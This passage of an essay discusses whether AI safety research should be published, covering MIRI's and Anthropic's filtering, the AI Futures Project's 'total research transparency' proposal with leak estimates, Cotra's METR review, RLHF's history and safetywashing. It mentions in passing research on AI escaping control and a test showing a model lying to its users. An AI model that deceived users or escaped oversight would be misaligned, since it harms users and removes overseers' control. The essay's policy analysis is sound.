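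Neither design replaced the Transformer, so the harm, if it was harm, was small. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan reviewed the arguments and recommended publishing by default, with exceptions decided case by case. Publication brings in new researchers and exposes mistakes, and in their view most interpretability results do little to speed up AI.

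Soares disagreed about the future more than the present. In a post that April he supported interpretability research, but warned that sharing it might become dangerous if the research started to succeed. This would be awkward, because researchers would have the most reason to hide the very results that others working on safety most need. They would also have to notice when the field became dangerous, and those who have always published everything may not think to check.

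### The case for showing everyone the research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, proposed almost the opposite of MIRI's rule. Its plan, covered in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI projects, which would show nearly all their research to the public as it happened. The group calls this openness "total research transparency".

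Code, experiments and algorithms would be open to anyone. Members of the public could buy time on the developers' computers to run their own experiments. The weights, some of the data and a few other secrets would stay inside guarded data centres, where not even the developers' staff could copy them. Total outgoing traffic from the research centres would be limited to about one megabyte a second, which would make the weights hard to steal. At one byte per parameter, copying out a model the size of Kimi K3 would take up the whole connection for about a month (2.8 million seconds), and everyone could see the traffic.

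The AI Futures Project's plan is nearly the opposite of Chinese practice. It would publish most of the training recipe and withhold the weights, whereas DeepSeek released R1's weights but withheld most of the recipe. The plan is closer to the priorities that researchers expressed in 2019.

The group compared three ways of running such projects and made very rough guesses at how much of their algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects elsewhere.

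| Approach | What leaves the research site | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, finished models and the researchers themselves | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Finished models only | 14% |

Much of the group's reasoning rests on the middle row. Researchers remember the ideas they work on, so a project that hides its papers but lets its staff leave would lose almost half. Full openness would raise the loss by another 20 percentage points, but thousands of outsiders could then check whether a model was safe, and companies would have less reason to race for new algorithms that everyone would see immediately. The group thinks bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. Someone who thinks the reverse should prefer the bottom row, although it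 would mean confining researchers to the site.

*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) supports the idea from experience. Cotra had just helped run METR's review of risks at four AI companies. METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of AI escaping control, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months, only a few people at METR could see all the answers. When more people could discuss them, they raised many new points.

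Cotra doesn't expect the plan to happen, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a more limited system built on outside auditors, which is METR's own line of work, and says it would be worse. The AI Futures Project also objects that if companies can't hide embarrassing results, they may avoid the safety tests most likely to produce them.

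### Why is it hard to separate safety from capabilities?

MIRI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project all want more safety research and slower progress in capabilities. MIRI and Anthropic try to separate safety research from capabilities research before anyone outside sees the work. The AI Futures Project would make the work public first, then have governments ban whatever looked too dangerous.

The sorting is meant to show how publishing a paper would change the margin *T* − *S*, where *T* is the time until somebody builds a dangerous system and *S* is the time until researchers know how to make it safe. If the paper brings the dangerous system forward by *c* months and the safety methods forward by *s* months, the margin changes by *s* − *c*. A paper that brings safety methods forward by three months and the dangerous system forward by one therefore adds two months, and if the numbers are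 swapped, it removes two. But nobody can measure *s* or *c* when deciding whether to publish, and *c* depends on people the author has never met.

Training from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, published a way to train a system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Later that year OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. The method made models better at doing what people asked, which is important for both safety and sales.

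Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended the work in 2023. He argued that researchers needed a basic solution before they could study harder problems, and that others would soon have found the method anyway. Critics think the work helped start the commercial race. ChatGPT came out five years after the first paper, so reviewers in 2017 would have had to foresee an industry that did not exist.

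Safety tests don't always distinguish safety research from work that makes models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared many language models' scores on general ability with their results on safety tests. On many of the safety tests, the more capable models did better. A team could therefore report progress in safety when it had mostly made a more capable model, and a rule that allows safety research to be published would allow that paper too.

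Some papers are easy to classify as safety or capabilities research. Rivals learn very little about training a better model from a test that shows a model lying to its users, and a technique that halves the cost of training does little for safety. Papers on making models more reliable or easier to steer are harder to classify, because customers will pay for both improvements. A company that sorts such papers in private can call them safety research to get credit for them, or capabilities research to justify not publishing them.
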